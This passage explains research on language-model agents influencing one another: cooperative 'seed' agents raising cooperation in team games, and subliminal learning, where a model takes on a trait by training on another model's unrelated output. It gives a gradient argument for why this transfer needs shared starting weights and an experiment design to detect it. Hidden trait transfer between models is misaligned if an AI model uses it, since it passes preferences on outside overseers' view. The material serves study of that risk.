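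The results of Hsing and colleagues suggest that influence doesn't depend on this familiarity. Among unmodified Llama agents, one cooperative Qwen seed raised cooperation to about 92%, and a seed trained from Llama raised it to 97.0%. Familiarity might explain the 5-point difference, but the seeds also differed in size, and results in single scenarios varied by more than 5 points between runs. A Qwen seed also raised cooperation among Mistral agents, from about 41% to 66%. A researcher can test whether a result applies beyond siblings by repeating the experiment with a listener from another model family.

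A different effect is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait by training on another model's unrelated output. A short calculation shows why Tang and colleagues found it far more often between models with identical starting weights. Let *θ* be the weights that the teacher and student both start from, and *θ* + *d* the teacher's weights after it has acquired a preference, with *d* small. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's initial outputs by about *Jd*, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.

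If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The part of this movement along *d* is proportional to |*Jd*|², which can't be negative. So the step moves the student towards the teacher's change in weights, or doesn't move it at all, even if the input is only a list of numbers. The argument fails for a student with different starting weights, because *Jd* no longer describes the difference between its outputs and the teacher's. It also covers only one small step on the teacher's full output, so longer training on sampled text may have a different effect.

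In a conversation, a partner can influence a sibling only through the text in its context, and the influence disappears when the researcher clears that text. In the team game, Hsing and colleagues replaced the seeds with unmodified agents once cooperation was high. In teams that had contained one seed, cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3%, still far above the usual 24.8%. The agents no longer had the earlier discussion in their context, but they could still see the result of the previous round. The researchers acknowledge that the agents may have been responding to that result, so the finding doesn't show that the agents had adopted a lasting norm.

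The distinction no longer holds if the experiment includes training. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes the deontological sibling on transcripts of its conversations and finds that it has become more consequentialist. It may have learned from its partner's arguments or picked up the preference from the partner's unrelated text. To tell which happened, the researcher can fine-tune one copy on the moral discussions and another on the partner's answers to questions about bicycle repair. If both copies become more consequentialist, subliminal learning is the likely cause. A model with a different base, trained on the same bicycle answers, should change much less.
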